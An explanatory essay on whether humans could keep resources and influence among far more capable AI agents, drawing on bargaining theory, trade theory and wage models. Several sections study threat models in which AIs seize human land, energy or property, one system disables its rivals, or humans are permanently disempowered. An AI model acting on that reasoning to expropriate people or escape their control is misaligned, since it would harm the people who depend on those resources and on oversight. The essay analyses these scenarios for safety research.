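# The bargaining power of humans among much more capable AI agents

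## What bargaining power is and why a weaker party may have any

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get a larger share of what an agreement produces. Economists developed the idea for cases such as an employer facing a union, where both sides gain from a deal but must settle how to divide the gains. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to people dealing with a large population of AI agents (programs that pursue goals over many steps and act on their own) that outperform humans at every task. They disagree about whether people could then keep a share of the world's resources and a say in how the world is run.

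Suppose that the agents run most firms. They design the products, staff the laboratories and trade with one another, and no agent or bloc of agents is strong enough to subdue the rest. People still own land, houses, shares and perhaps legal title to many of the machines. Few of them work, because an agent does almost any job better. Most have become rentiers, people who live on income from property. They have less to fear from falling wages than from expropriation, which is the taking of property, by force or by law, without the owner's free consent or fair payment.

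Parts of this picture already have some support. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe a new layer of the economy in which agents transact at a scale and speed that people cannot directly oversee. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, thinks AI systems could outnumber people once phones, computers and cars all carry them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that human-level general intelligence may arrive as a decentralised economy of specialised agents, because specialists are cheaper to run than one system that does everything. Its version is milder because people still direct the agents and check their work.

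The weakest assumption is that no agent dominates. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model a race in which the first powerful system tries to disable all the others. It succeeds if it can mount an attack in less time than its head start plus the time a rival needs to mount a defence. In their illustrative calculations, if the head start is months and attacks take days, the chance of a single winner is at least 92%. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats whether one AI will dominate as hard to predict, and adds that several AIs might agree to build one successor that represents them all. Agents that are copies of one model may also act as a bloc from the start. If there is in effect only one agent, any argument about rules among the strong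 no longer applies, but the arithmetic of bargaining still does.

That arithmetic requires few assumptions about the agents. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, infers the preferences of an AI population from what its members reliably do and makes no claim about their inner states. "Wants" can be read in the same behavioral sense throughout.

### Splitting a hundred

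The standard rule for dividing the proceeds of a deal comes from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party ends up with if they reach no agreement, including any harm the other side then does to it. A party's gain from a proposed deal is whatever the deal gives it above that point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, showed that a few conditions single out one deal, the one that maximizes the product of the two gains. The conditions require that the parties not pass up a deal both would prefer, that removing options they would not have chosen not change the result, and that parties in symmetrical positions gain equally, which is how Nash expressed equal bargaining skill. Where money can change hands freely, the rule gives both sides the same money profit.

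For example, a group of people might own a valley with water and a grid connection where a firm run by AI agents wants to build. Without a deal, the people make 20 a year from the valley and the firm makes 50 somewhere else. Together they can make 100, so the gains from trade (the amount by which they do better together than separately) are 30. Nash's rule gives each side half of that, so the people get 35 and the firm gets 65. The product of their gains is 15 times 15, or 225. A split of 30 to 70 would mean gains of 10 and 20, with a product of only 200.

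So far, the weaker side gets half of the gain even though it owns and produces less, because the firm cannot get any of the extra 30 without it.

Now suppose that the firm could take the valley by force. Seizure would waste some of the valley's value through damage, legal trouble and the loss of people who know the place, so the firm would net 80 instead of 100 and the people would get nothing. The disagreement point therefore moves from 20 for the people and 50 for the firm to 0 and 80. Both sides still do better with a deal, because it saves the 20 that seizure would waste. The same rule splits that 20 evenly, so the people get 10 and the firm gets 90.

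Nobody used force, and total output rose from 70 to 100. The people signed because 10 is better than nothing, but they had 20 before the firm arrived. That 20 is their no-interaction baseline, meaning what a party would have if the other did not exist. For humans as a whole, the baseline is their position before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side its disagreement point but not its baseline. The difference is easy to miss because the two are usually the same in ordinary commerce. If a baker and a customer can't agree on a price, for example, each keeps what they brought.

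Nash's 1950 paper assumes that coincidence by covering only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations where threats play a role, so a party's fallback could depend on what the other side was able to do to it. An AI could worsen people's fallback without military force. As Mohseni points out, outbidding people for land, energy and materials also reduces what they keep if bargaining fails.

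The firm will refuse any deal that gives it less than the 80 it could seize, so the people can never get more than 20, whether or not the bargaining follows Nash's formula and whoever negotiates for them. Skill only affects where they end up between 0 and 20. A common variant of Nash's rule gives the more patient or skilful party a larger share of the gain. If the firm takes nine tenths of the gain, the people get 2 under the threat of seizure and 23 when each side can only walk away. With a safe fallback, the people therefore get more through poor negotiators than they could through the best negotiators under threat.

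The economist James Buchanan had reached the same conclusion about human societies. *The Limits of Liberty* (Buchanan, 1975) begins with two Robinson Crusoes on separate islands, then puts them on the same one, where each can grow food, guard a store of it or raid the other's. If they are unequal enough, the agreement that ends the raiding may resemble a contract of slavery, in which the weak produce for the strong in return for a little more than bare subsistence. Both are better off than when they were fighting, but the weaker Crusoe was better off still when each kept what he produced.

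### What moves the split

If the money can be divided freely and both sides bargain equally well, the weaker side gets half of (the total + its own fallback − the other side's fallback). In the peaceful case, that is half of (100 + 20 − 50), or 35. Lowering the firm's fallback by ten therefore helps the people as much as raising their own by ten. Leverage is the ability to lower the other side's fallback, by withholding something it needs or imposing a loss on it.

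| If there is no deal | People have | Firm has | Split of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 20 | 50 | 35 to 65 |
| Each works alone, and the firm has no good site elsewhere | 20 | 10 | 55 to 45 |
| The firm seizes the valley and nets 80 | 0 | 80 | 10 to 90 |
| The firm seizes the valley and nets 60 | 0 | 60 | 20 to 80 |

In the last row, resistance, or anything else that makes seizure wasteful, has brought the people back to their baseline. Resistance can help them even if they would lose. If they could push the firm's takings from seizure below 50, the firm would do better to build elsewhere, so its threat of seizure would not be credible and the split would return to 35 and 65.

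A weaker party may therefore have more than one source of protection, the most familiar of which is being needed. The valley's owners have something to sell as long as the firm would do worse without them. Even someone who is worse at every task can be worth trading with because of comparative advantage, which means giving up less of other goods than the other party does to produce a given good. But being needed doesn't guarantee the owners a good price. If the next valley offers the same water and grid connection, the firm can push the price down by making the two sets of owners compete.

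The ability to do damage in a fight can also protect a party, even one that produces almost nothing. In another of Buchanan's examples, one islander is well placed to grow food and the other is so badly placed that raiding yields more than farming. The poor farmer won't agree to a rule that everyone keeps their own produce until the rich one hands over enough goods to make peace worth more to both. The rich farmer gives up goods only because the poor one can do damage that matters, and against agents that produce far more than people do, the damage would have to be large. Weak parties can sometimes gain power from allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small states often get their way as members of coalitions, and they suggest that people might do the same among rival AIs. They also warn that people could become civilian casualties in a conflict between AIs.

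Rules that the strong want to keep for their own reasons can also protect a weaker party. Agents that trade with one another each have property that the others could take. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that the law let AIs own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing they run on, and argues that they would stay loyal to such a legal order partly because it protects them from other AIs. If people hold their property under the same rules, an agent that robs them weakens rules that every agent relies on. If the firm in the valley seized the owners' property, its trading partners would then penalize it, even if the owners were quite helpless.

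The main question is whether the rules would have to include people. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement argues that they would not, because AIs could respect each other's property and still take ours, much as a farmer who collects eggs from a hen gets no reputation as a thief. The comparison is strong, but people, unlike hens, would start out as owners within the system of property. The answer therefore depends on whether the agents would lose anything by pushing them out.

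### Being cared about

All three protections work even on a party that is indifferent to the people it deals with. They differ from alignment, which is the degree to which an AI system's goals give weight to what humans want. An aligned firm might leave the valley's owners 20 when they would have signed for 10, and the extra 10 is a gift. The gift may be very reliable, and it is worth as much to the owners as any other money, but they have no way to get it back if the firm's goals change. Mohseni's model includes a useful test for telling bargaining power from care, which is to set the AI's care to zero and see whether people still end up above their baseline.

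A blog post from the research group AI Impacts argues that people might end up depending entirely on AIs caring about them. People who lose their jobs to AI would probably also lose to it as investors, political strategists and persuaders, and would then have only the power that AIs chose to give them. How much care would be enough is unclear. In *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"...*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant distinguishes between two kinds of AI. The first would prefer that Earth survived, but that preference is outweighed by everything else it could do with the resources. The second, the only kind that would keep people alive, actually accepts small losses for their sake when making a decision.

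Humans might have more leverage among many powerful AIs than under one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new system has a one in ten chance of being aligned. A single system that came to rule the world would then probably not be aligned, but if many systems shared power, about a tenth of them would be. Those aligned systems would have to bargain with the rest, and because they care about humans, they could use their own bargaining power on humans' behalf.

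### Survival, comfort and power

Forecasts about people among stronger AIs often seem to contradict each other because they are about different outcomes. The minimum is that people survive. A better outcome is that they also live comfortably, and having a real share of power is different from both.

People's comfort depends on how much they receive, not on their share of the total. Suppose the joint project in the valley grows from 100 to 1,000. If seizure would still waste only 20, Nash's rule gives the people 10, the same as before. If seizure would waste a tenth of whatever is there, they get 50, which is two and a half times their old income and a twentieth of the total. They could live very well on that and still be unable to stop the firm from rewriting the lease.

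*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls this last condition permanent disempowerment and defines it as the lasting loss of meaningful human influence over where civilisation goes, and of any realistic way to restore it. The paper stresses that humans could survive and prosper materially in this condition. Whether handing decisions to machines disempowers people depends on whether they can still revise the arrangement, and they may keep effective decision rights and institutions that let them do so.

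The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* goes further and argues that people are likely to end up comfortable but powerless if AI development continues on its present course. AIs that cared even slightly about human welfare could give people a good life with a small share of their resources and keep nearly everything else. In that world, people could live pleasantly on their rents and still have lost control of the future, so predictions of either outcome could be correct.

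## What trade theory promises the weaker party

Optimists about human bargaining power often start from the economist David Ricardo's 1817 result that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. If the same holds between people and AI agents, people will have something worth selling however capable the agents become. But the result does not determine how much people would earn by selling it, or whether the agents would have to buy it.

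### Hamburgers and cat videos

The forum post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* illustrates Ricardo's result with an example about energy use. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it has an absolute advantage in both, meaning it can make each with fewer resources. But the AI gives up four hamburgers for every video it makes, while the person gives up only one, so the person has the comparative advantage in videos.

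Suppose the person makes a video and sells it to the AI for two hamburgers. The person has used 10,000 joules and now has two hamburgers instead of one. The AI has used 10 joules to make the hamburgers and received a video that would have taken it 20 joules to make, so it has saved 10. Any price between one and four hamburgers would leave both better off. The price within that range depends on bargaining and on how many other people have videos to sell.

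If the AI can take the person's energy, it gains much more than it would by trading. With 10,000 joules it could make 500 videos or 2,000 hamburgers. That much energy is a thousand times what it saves by trading, before subtracting any losses from the seizure. In the post's example, the person can make a hundred videos a day and the world lasts only one day. By the post's calculation, the AI would attempt a seizure even with one chance in 50,000 of success. That figure makes sense if the AI loses about one video by failing. If failure also ended the day's trade, which saves the AI 1,000 joules, it would need a chance of about one in 1,000. Both thresholds are very low, though a serious penalty for trying would raise them.

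In the same example, people can get rich by owning energy that nobody can take from them, even though they would earn almost nothing by working. The AI can make almost 2,000 hamburgers with 10,000 joules, so it could offer nearly that many for the energy. It would never offer more than four for a video, so the owner has no reason to make videos.

### What the theorem takes for granted

When economists say that both sides gain from trade, they mean compared with not trading. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, another forum post, points out that this comparison makes sense only if each party can refuse the deal and keep what it has. In the post's example, a dictator of England conquers Portugal and orders the Portuguese to make wine. The dictator would still assign work by comparative advantage, because that yields the most output, but whether the Portuguese gained anything would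 depend on the dictator's preferences. Specialization creates the surplus in Ricardo's model, but the weaker side is protected from losing by the assumption that each party's disagreement point, meaning what it gets if there is no deal, equals what it would have had without any interaction.

Trading nations often come close to meeting the condition. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* notes that hardly any nation is better than another at everything, that most of a country's value lies in infrastructure and people that an invader would find hard to rebuild or win over, and that war would damage the invader too. An AI that only wanted the energy would have fewer of these reasons to hold back.

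The gains from trade also have to exceed the effort of dealing with the other party. In the joule example, the AI can save at most 15 joules on a video, and only if it gives the person the fewest joules they would accept. If finding the person, explaining the order and checking the result used more than that, the AI would make the video itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem in a June 2026 interview with two economists, Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Philip Trammell, of the research group Epoch. Patel suggested that firms designed for AI labor would run thousands of times faster than people and communicate in forms that people can't follow, so hiring a human might not be worth the trouble even where comparative advantage favored it. Trammell agreed. Firms now keep people in some jobs because an AI that does nine tenths of the work badly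 can spoil the product, and Trammell thinks a slow or unreliable human could later spoil it in the same way.

The theorem also assumes that each party's capacity to work is fixed. England cannot turn Portuguese workers into English ones, but the energy, land and materials that support a person could support more AI instead. To make a video, a person who owned no energy would have to buy 10,000 joules, competing with AIs that can turn the same energy into 2,000 hamburgers, and could then sell the video for at most four hamburgers. That person would still have a comparative advantage in videos but couldn't live on it. Ricardo's result doesn't guarantee that pay stays above the subsistence wage, the lowest pay on which a worker can stay alive.

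### Scarce computing power

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith gives the best-known argument that human work could still pay well. It relies on AI being limited by computing power, or compute, which human brains don't use. However much compute the world has, whatever is used for one job can't be used for another.

In Smith's example, a gigaflop of compute produces $1,000 of value an hour doing a doctor's job and $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the compute for medicine would forgo $1,000 an hour, so the human sees the patient. Smith adds that AI would make customers rich, and that people in a society with an average income of $10 million might readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

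The example works only while the $2,000 jobs use up all the compute. Suppose compute expands until the best unfilled use of a gigaflop is worth $500. AI doctors are then worth running, and if patients value one AI appointment as much as five human ones, a human doctor can charge no more than $100. Further expansion lowers that limit. Smith answers such objections by arguing that more abundant AI creates more wealth, which creates more demand for AI and keeps its time valuable. That may be true, but it depends on how fast people find new uses for compute, which comparative advantage doesn't determine.

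The evidence so far is mixed. Computing has been getting cheaper for decades, which Trammell described to Patel as a sign that the value of computation halves every 18 months. But Patel noted that the H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though the world had far more compute. A May 2026 article on the economics site Econlib supports Smith's position, with the caveat that the floor under wages falls as compute gets cheaper. The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, fell 280-fold in two years. According to the article, this can't go on because transistors could shrink only about another 140-fold before reaching the width of an atom. But 140-fold is the reduction in width, and chips have two dimensions, so density could rise far more, and factories can also make more chips.

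Smith makes an exception for energy, which people also need. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith mentions horses, whose owners found more profitable uses for the land and effort spent on them, and the cash crops that are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. Smith doubts that AI will have this effect, because governments would probably intervene and because the supply of compute is also limited by chip factories, with the cost of a new one doubling every four years.

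Smith reposted the essay in 2026 with a new introduction that presented it as a case for legal limits on the energy and land that data centers use. Smith also says the argument assumes humans own the AI. Good wages then depend on people having enough political power to impose such limits and enough security to keep owning the AI, but that power and security are much of what people hoped to get from being useful.

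### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Some enthusiasts for faster AI development claim that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth...*, using an extreme case of competition for energy in which AIs set out to collect all of the Sun's light. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that light. He compares asking the AIs to leave a gap for Earth to asking Bernard Arnault for $77, the same share of a $170 billion fortune, and argues that Arnault would refuse even though he would hardly notice the loss.

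Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either, and compares the idea to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault would enjoy the cookie that much, he won't pay $77 if he can buy one for less elsewhere. To outbid the AIs, people would have to use Earth's sunlight to make something the AIs valued more than whatever the AIs could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if people could do that.

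This analogy defeats the argument from the size of the solar system, which is all Yudkowsky says it is for. But it only covers what Arnault would give away or pay for, and leaves out who owns the sunlight to begin with. Arnault won't give a stranger $77, but he also doesn't take $77 from strangers, partly because the law would punish him. If people had a secure claim to Earth's sunlight, the AIs would have to make them an offer, and people who need the light to live could refuse it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the related point that Yudkowsky's other examples, which involve conquest, don't show Ricardo's theorem failing, because it never covered such cases. The post still predicts that the theorem's conditions won't hold for a superintelligence, which could take what it wanted or force people to produce it.

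A second answer is that $77 is so little that an AI that cared even slightly about people would spend it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued along these lines, as readers of Yudkowsky's post pointed out. Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would keep everyone alive if an AI wanted that. But people would then survive because of the AI's alignment rather than their own bargaining power.

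Yudkowsky expects that at least one AI would want all the sunlight, because an easygoing system that ignored hard problems would be less profitable, and its developers or their competitors would go on to build a more persistent one. Having many agents doesn't protect humans unless the modest ones restrain the greedy ones.

### Wages when machines can do every job

Growth models describe more exactly what happens to pay. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much compute a machine needs for each. In their model, production requires every task, so a shortage of one limits what the others can produce.

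Machines take over the simplest tasks first. This initially raises wages, because output grows and only people can do the remaining tasks. As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the ones that are left. Past a certain point, there are more workers than those tasks can employ, so some have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's pay falls to the cost of renting an equally productive machine.

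The threshold depends on the number of machines per worker. In one illustration, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labor, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall about 85% by the time they can do 91%. Workers could see their pay rise for years and take it as evidence that automation was good for them.

Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages change as automation spreads. If machines take 20 years to master every task, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines take five years, wages collapse after about three. Output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat. The values they use imply that wages fall by about 64% overall, from 1.40 to 0.50. The simulations leave out other technical progress, which could raise wages again. Wages can also keep rising if some tasks always remain beyond machines and automation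 is slow enough for investment to keep up.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. It separates work that is essential to growth, such as producing energy and food, from work that is not, such as crafts and hospitality. As compute grows without limit, machines end up doing some of every kind of essential work. If one kind were left to people alone, as Ricardo's logic might suggest, their fixed number would hold back the whole economy. Restrepo notes that this is consistent with textbook trade theory, in which a large enough country makes both goods itself and sets their relative price.

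If all work is essential, output ends up as:

output = A × (compute + the compute it would take to replace all workers)

A worker earns A, the output per unit of compute, times the amount of compute needed to do the same job. If the job takes 100 units and each yields $3, the worker earns $300, however large the economy becomes. More compute raises total output but not the wage, so Smith's hope that AI's time will become ever more valuable fails in this model. Non-essential work that people keep for themselves pays even less than the value of the compute needed to do it, since otherwise someone would automate it.

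Labor's share of income therefore shrinks toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, 10²¹ for all the world's computers and 10⁵⁴ for what computers might reach in the long run. Eight billion brains together perform between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸, still far more than today's computers. But if computers reached the long-run figure, workers would receive less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

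Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way. In a competitive economy that already gets the most from its resources, the move could not raise total output, so the group must have been producing, and earning, at least as much before it left as it would in the zone. The no-interaction baseline therefore sets a floor under wages.

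Restrepo's wage floor is consistent with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the floor is lower than it sounds. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute, and in Korinek and Suh's basic model the wage is the same under full automation as under no automation. In both models, people keep what they could earn without the machines but lose the premium they earn today for being necessary to production with machines.

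Wages can fall below even that floor if something besides labor is scarce. A zone without AGI needs land and energy, and Restrepo accepts that it would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and find that wages can then fall further. In a simulation where a tenth of all income goes to the resource's owners, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25 years, even though there are always some tasks machines can't do. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own those resources just as they own their labor. Landowners could live on the higher rents, but people who had no land, or whose land had been taken, could not.

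### A model in which trade stops

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly bleaker result in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*. In their model, much stronger agents can end up giving weaker ones no economic benefit, because the two groups stop trading. A fixed amount of money circulates among the agents. Each agent divides its spending between itself and the others in proportions that never change, and chooses the proportions that bring it the most benefit per period in the long run. That benefit depends on how much it gets for each dollar and how many dollars come back to it.

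Suppose agent B spends all its money on agent A's goods. A ends up with all the money if it buys only from itself, but each ends up with half if A spends everything on B's goods. Switching is therefore worthwhile for A only if B's goods give it at least twice as much benefit per dollar as its own. Cai and colleagues show that two agents will trade only if each can at least double its benefit per dollar by buying from the other.

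They then consider two strong agents and two weak ones, and assume that either strong seller gives any buyer more per dollar than either weak seller does. The strong agents therefore never buy from the weak ones. Any dollar that a weak agent spends on a strong one never comes back, so a weak agent that kept buying from the strong ones would eventually run out of money and does better to stop.

The assumption about sellers fixes the benefit per dollar, so weak sellers cannot cut their prices. This effectively rules out comparative advantage. In the joule example, by contrast, people can make their videos more attractive by accepting fewer hamburgers. In an ordinary market, prices among the weak would fall as they had less money to spend, until the strong found something worth buying.

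Other assumptions also reduce what a weak agent gains from trade. Because spending shares are permanent, it can't make a single valuable purchase, such as a cure for a disease, and then stop. It also counts only the long-run average, so benefits in the meantime are worth nothing to it. Cai and colleagues list discounting (giving more weight to earlier benefits) and a growing money supply as extensions for future work. But their model is more favorable to the weak than the paper's title suggests, because nobody takes their property or outbids them for land, so they go on trading with each other at roughly their no-interaction baseline.

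These objections leave a narrower worry, that people who buy from machines but have nothing the machines' owners want will gradually run down their wealth. In the version Patel put to Imas and Trammell, people will pay each other for some services, but part of their money will always go to an automated economy that doesn't need to buy anything from them.

### What people want from other people

In *What will be scarce?*, an essay from April 2026, Imas argues that spending on human services could remain large. The essay describes a "relational sector" in which the human is part of what the customer pays for, as with teachers, nurses, therapists and hosts. Imas starts from farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. If AI makes most goods cheap,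 Imas expects richer customers to spend more on things whose value depends on a person having made or done them.

Some of the support comes from experiments. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical product once they learned that some others, chosen at random, could not buy it. When Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid on art prints, being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and AI-generated ones by 21%. The experiments are good evidence that people value exclusive things and that AI involvement weakens the effect. They can't show how much of a very rich society's income would go to human work, and Imas told Patel that economists lack the demand data to say. The essay accepts that labor's share of income may fall, though not to zero, and says that its argument fits rich countries best.

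Trammell expects the share to be small with AI, though he says it could go either way. He reasons by analogy to a Mongolian of the distant past, who might have predicted that in a world full of machines everyone would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed negligible. Trammell also points out that people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than others and may come to own most of the wealth, in which case their tastes will matter most.

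The preference for humans may also weaken. Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist if a machine knew them perfectly and never got tired, or deny a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. Societies could still reserve some jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even under AGI. Trammell thinks such restrictions would be temporary, because political systems run by AI would probably outcompete those that kept them.

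Imas sees no reason why an autonomous AI would prefer to deal with humans, so the customers for human services would be other humans. A landlord might pay a human teacher, who then buys food from an automated farm. If people own the farm, they can spend that money on human services again. If the owners are AI agents that buy nothing from people, the landlord's next payment has to come out of rent, so even the teacher's job depends on the landlord keeping the land.

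## Bargaining when the stronger side stops needing the weaker

Even if comparative advantage leaves people with something to sell, they may earn less than they did before AI. How much an AI would pay them depends on how much worse it would do without them. Mohseni builds a bargaining model around that difference, in which humans can start out essential to the AI and end up contributing nothing. The model's central term, mutualism, comes from biology, where it means a relationship that benefits both partners. In the model, it means that both sides end up better off than if they had not interacted.

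### Dividing one unit of resources

The model has one unit of resources, which can stand for all the land, energy and materials in the world. Humans get a share and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is:

human payoff = 1 − e^(−s × human share)

Here s is the productivity of resources in human hands. In the formula, each additional bit of resources is worth less to people than the one before. Before AI, humans had the whole unit of resources and s was 1, which gave them a baseline payoff of about 0.63. AI then raises s, for example through better crops and medicines. If s reaches 4, people need only a quarter of the resources to get the same payoff.

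The AI has its own goal, and its output toward that goal at its full rate is its capability times its share of the resources. An AI with a capability of 100 that kept all the resources would produce 100 at its full rate. It works at that rate only if humans get enough to sustain the labor, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise it produces a fraction of that output, and this fraction is called its independence. An AI with an independence of 0 can produce nothing without people, and one with an independence of 1 produces just as much without them.

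Alignment is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to the human payoff relative to its own output. Each side also has a cost of conflict, the amount it loses if bargaining fails. This is a fraction of the pre-AI payoff for humans and a fraction of full output for the AI.

### What an indifferent AI would pay

An AI with zero alignment, a capability of 100 and an independence of 0.6 would produce 60 alone. If it left people the quarter of the resources they need and they cooperated, it would produce 75, so it gains by doing this. It would leave them up to 40% if it had to. At an independence of 0.8, it would produce 80 alone, which is more than 75, and would leave people at most 20%. Their payoff would then be 0.55, below the baseline.

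An indifferent AI never pays more than the fraction of its output that depends on people. When people need a quarter of the resources, exchange can therefore keep them above their baseline only while independence is below 0.75. (This assumes that sustaining human labor takes no more than a quarter. If it takes more, that larger share sets the limit.)

This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI ten times as capable would produce 600 alone and 750 with human help, so it would face the same choice. A very capable AI that couldn't make chips without human help would still have to pay people for them. But comparative advantage guarantees only that independence is below 1. If people add 5% to what the AI can do, they can get at most 5% of the resources and a payoff of at most 0.18, which is less than a third of their baseline.

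People can also get more if a breakdown would hurt the AI. Mohseni's general condition is that an AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them above their baseline only if:

(1 − independence) + cost humans can impose > share humans need

The table shows the most that the AI would leave for people rather than let bargaining fail, assuming a capability of 100 and a needed share of 25%.

| Independence | AI's output alone | Most it would leave people | Most it would leave if they could also cost it 20 |
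|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 25% | 45% |
| 0.90 | 90 | 10% | 30% |
| 1.00 | 100 | 0% | 20% |

If the AI were fully independent of people, they would need to be able to reduce its output by more than a quarter. The AI's capability does matter here, because the loss is measured as a fraction of what it can produce. The ability to destroy 30 units is worth 30% of the resources against an AI that makes 100, and 3% against one that makes 1,000. Laws also count as leverage if the AI would lose enough by breaking them. Mohseni doesn't call a relationship based only on threats a mutualism, since the AI would be better off without humans.

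Mohseni assumes, without deriving it, that independence rises with capability and that the damage people can do does not keep up. Either assumption could be wrong. If the economy keeps producing new tasks that only people can do, independence may never get close to 1. A bigger AI economy might also have more to lose from an attack on, say, its power supply.

The condition determines only whether a good deal is possible. Whether people get it depends on bargaining power, meaning advantages such as patience or speed that aren't already reflected in the fallbacks. Suppose independence is 0.5 and a breakdown would leave people with half of their pre-AI payoff. With equal bargaining power, Nash's rule gives them about 26% of the resources, barely more than they need. If the AI has four fifths of the bargaining power, they get about 17% and a payoff of 0.49, although the AI would have accepted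 giving them up to half. As the AI's share of that power approaches 100%, it gives people only enough to keep them working or to match their fallback, whichever is more, even if it depends on them completely.

Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. A deal that would have put both sides above their baselines existed in 62% of them, but humans and an indifferent AI reached one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. A more telling exercise raises the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power together, along with the cost of conflict for humans. A deal that would put both sides above their baselines then remains possible until independence reaches 0.67, but humans fall below theirs at about 0.34, so they could lose out while the AI still needs them for most of what it does.

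### Care once the need has gone

When the AI is fully independent of people and loses nothing from conflict, any resources it leaves to people set back its own goal, so it will leave them some only if it cares about them. In the model, an AI with a capability of 10 that leaves people a quarter of the resources loses 2.5 units of output and gives people a payoff of 0.63. To accept that trade, it must weight a unit of human payoff about four times as heavily as a unit of its own output, which requires an alignment of at least 0.80. With a capability of 100, it loses 25 units by leaving the same quarter, and the minimum alignment rises to 0.975.

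These are minimums that hold under any bargaining rule. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirements are about 0.87 and 0.985. Mohseni also compared Nash's rule with two other standard ways of splitting gains. Once independence was above 0.8, the median requirement was between 0.96 and 0.97 under each.

Engineers cannot use these numbers as targets, because they depend on the units chosen. Counting the AI's output in tens would turn a capability of 100 into 10 and a required alignment of 0.975 into 0.80, with nothing changed in the world. But for any fixed choice of units, the required alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, provided that what the AI can do with an extra unit of resources keeps growing relative to what people can do with it. Mohseni calls this condition the premise of insatiable goals, and much of the argument over the model is about whether it is true.

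### Competition among people and among AIs

The analysis so far assumes that people bargain as a bloc. Suppose two regions can each supply all the electricity an AI needs. Each had a payoff of 0.63 before AI, and each would drop to 0.40 without a deal. If the first region asks for 0.60, the second can win the contract by asking for 0.55, and the first can reply with 0.50. The bidding stops at 0.40, because below that a region does better without the contract. Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs the electricity. Even an AI with an independence of 0 leaves each supplier with no more than it would get without a deal, if another supplier will do just as well.

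The undercutting hurts people only because their fallback is already below their baseline. If each region could have kept its 0.63 without a deal, competition could not have pushed any region lower.

Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, which could be a coalition of suppliers that acts together or a small group that owns a bottleneck. This complicates proposals to control AI through chips and data centers, because such control may give someone leverage over AI without giving it to people in general. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5% of the population controls the input that the AI depends on. That group stays above its baseline without any alignment until independence passes 0.92, while the other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when independence is 0.5. But the example also assumes that the majority has less bargaining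 power and would lose more in a conflict. When Mohseni made the two groups equal in both respects, the majority needed no alignment at 0.5 either, so the gap comes from those two assumptions and not from ownership of the bottleneck. Undercutting is one reason to think the majority would bargain from a weaker position.

Competition among AIs increases what people can get for their help, but not beyond what that help is worth. If several AIs bid for it, they raise their offers until the winner gains nothing from the deal. At an independence of 0.9, people get 10% of the resources however many AIs compete, and at 1 they get nothing.

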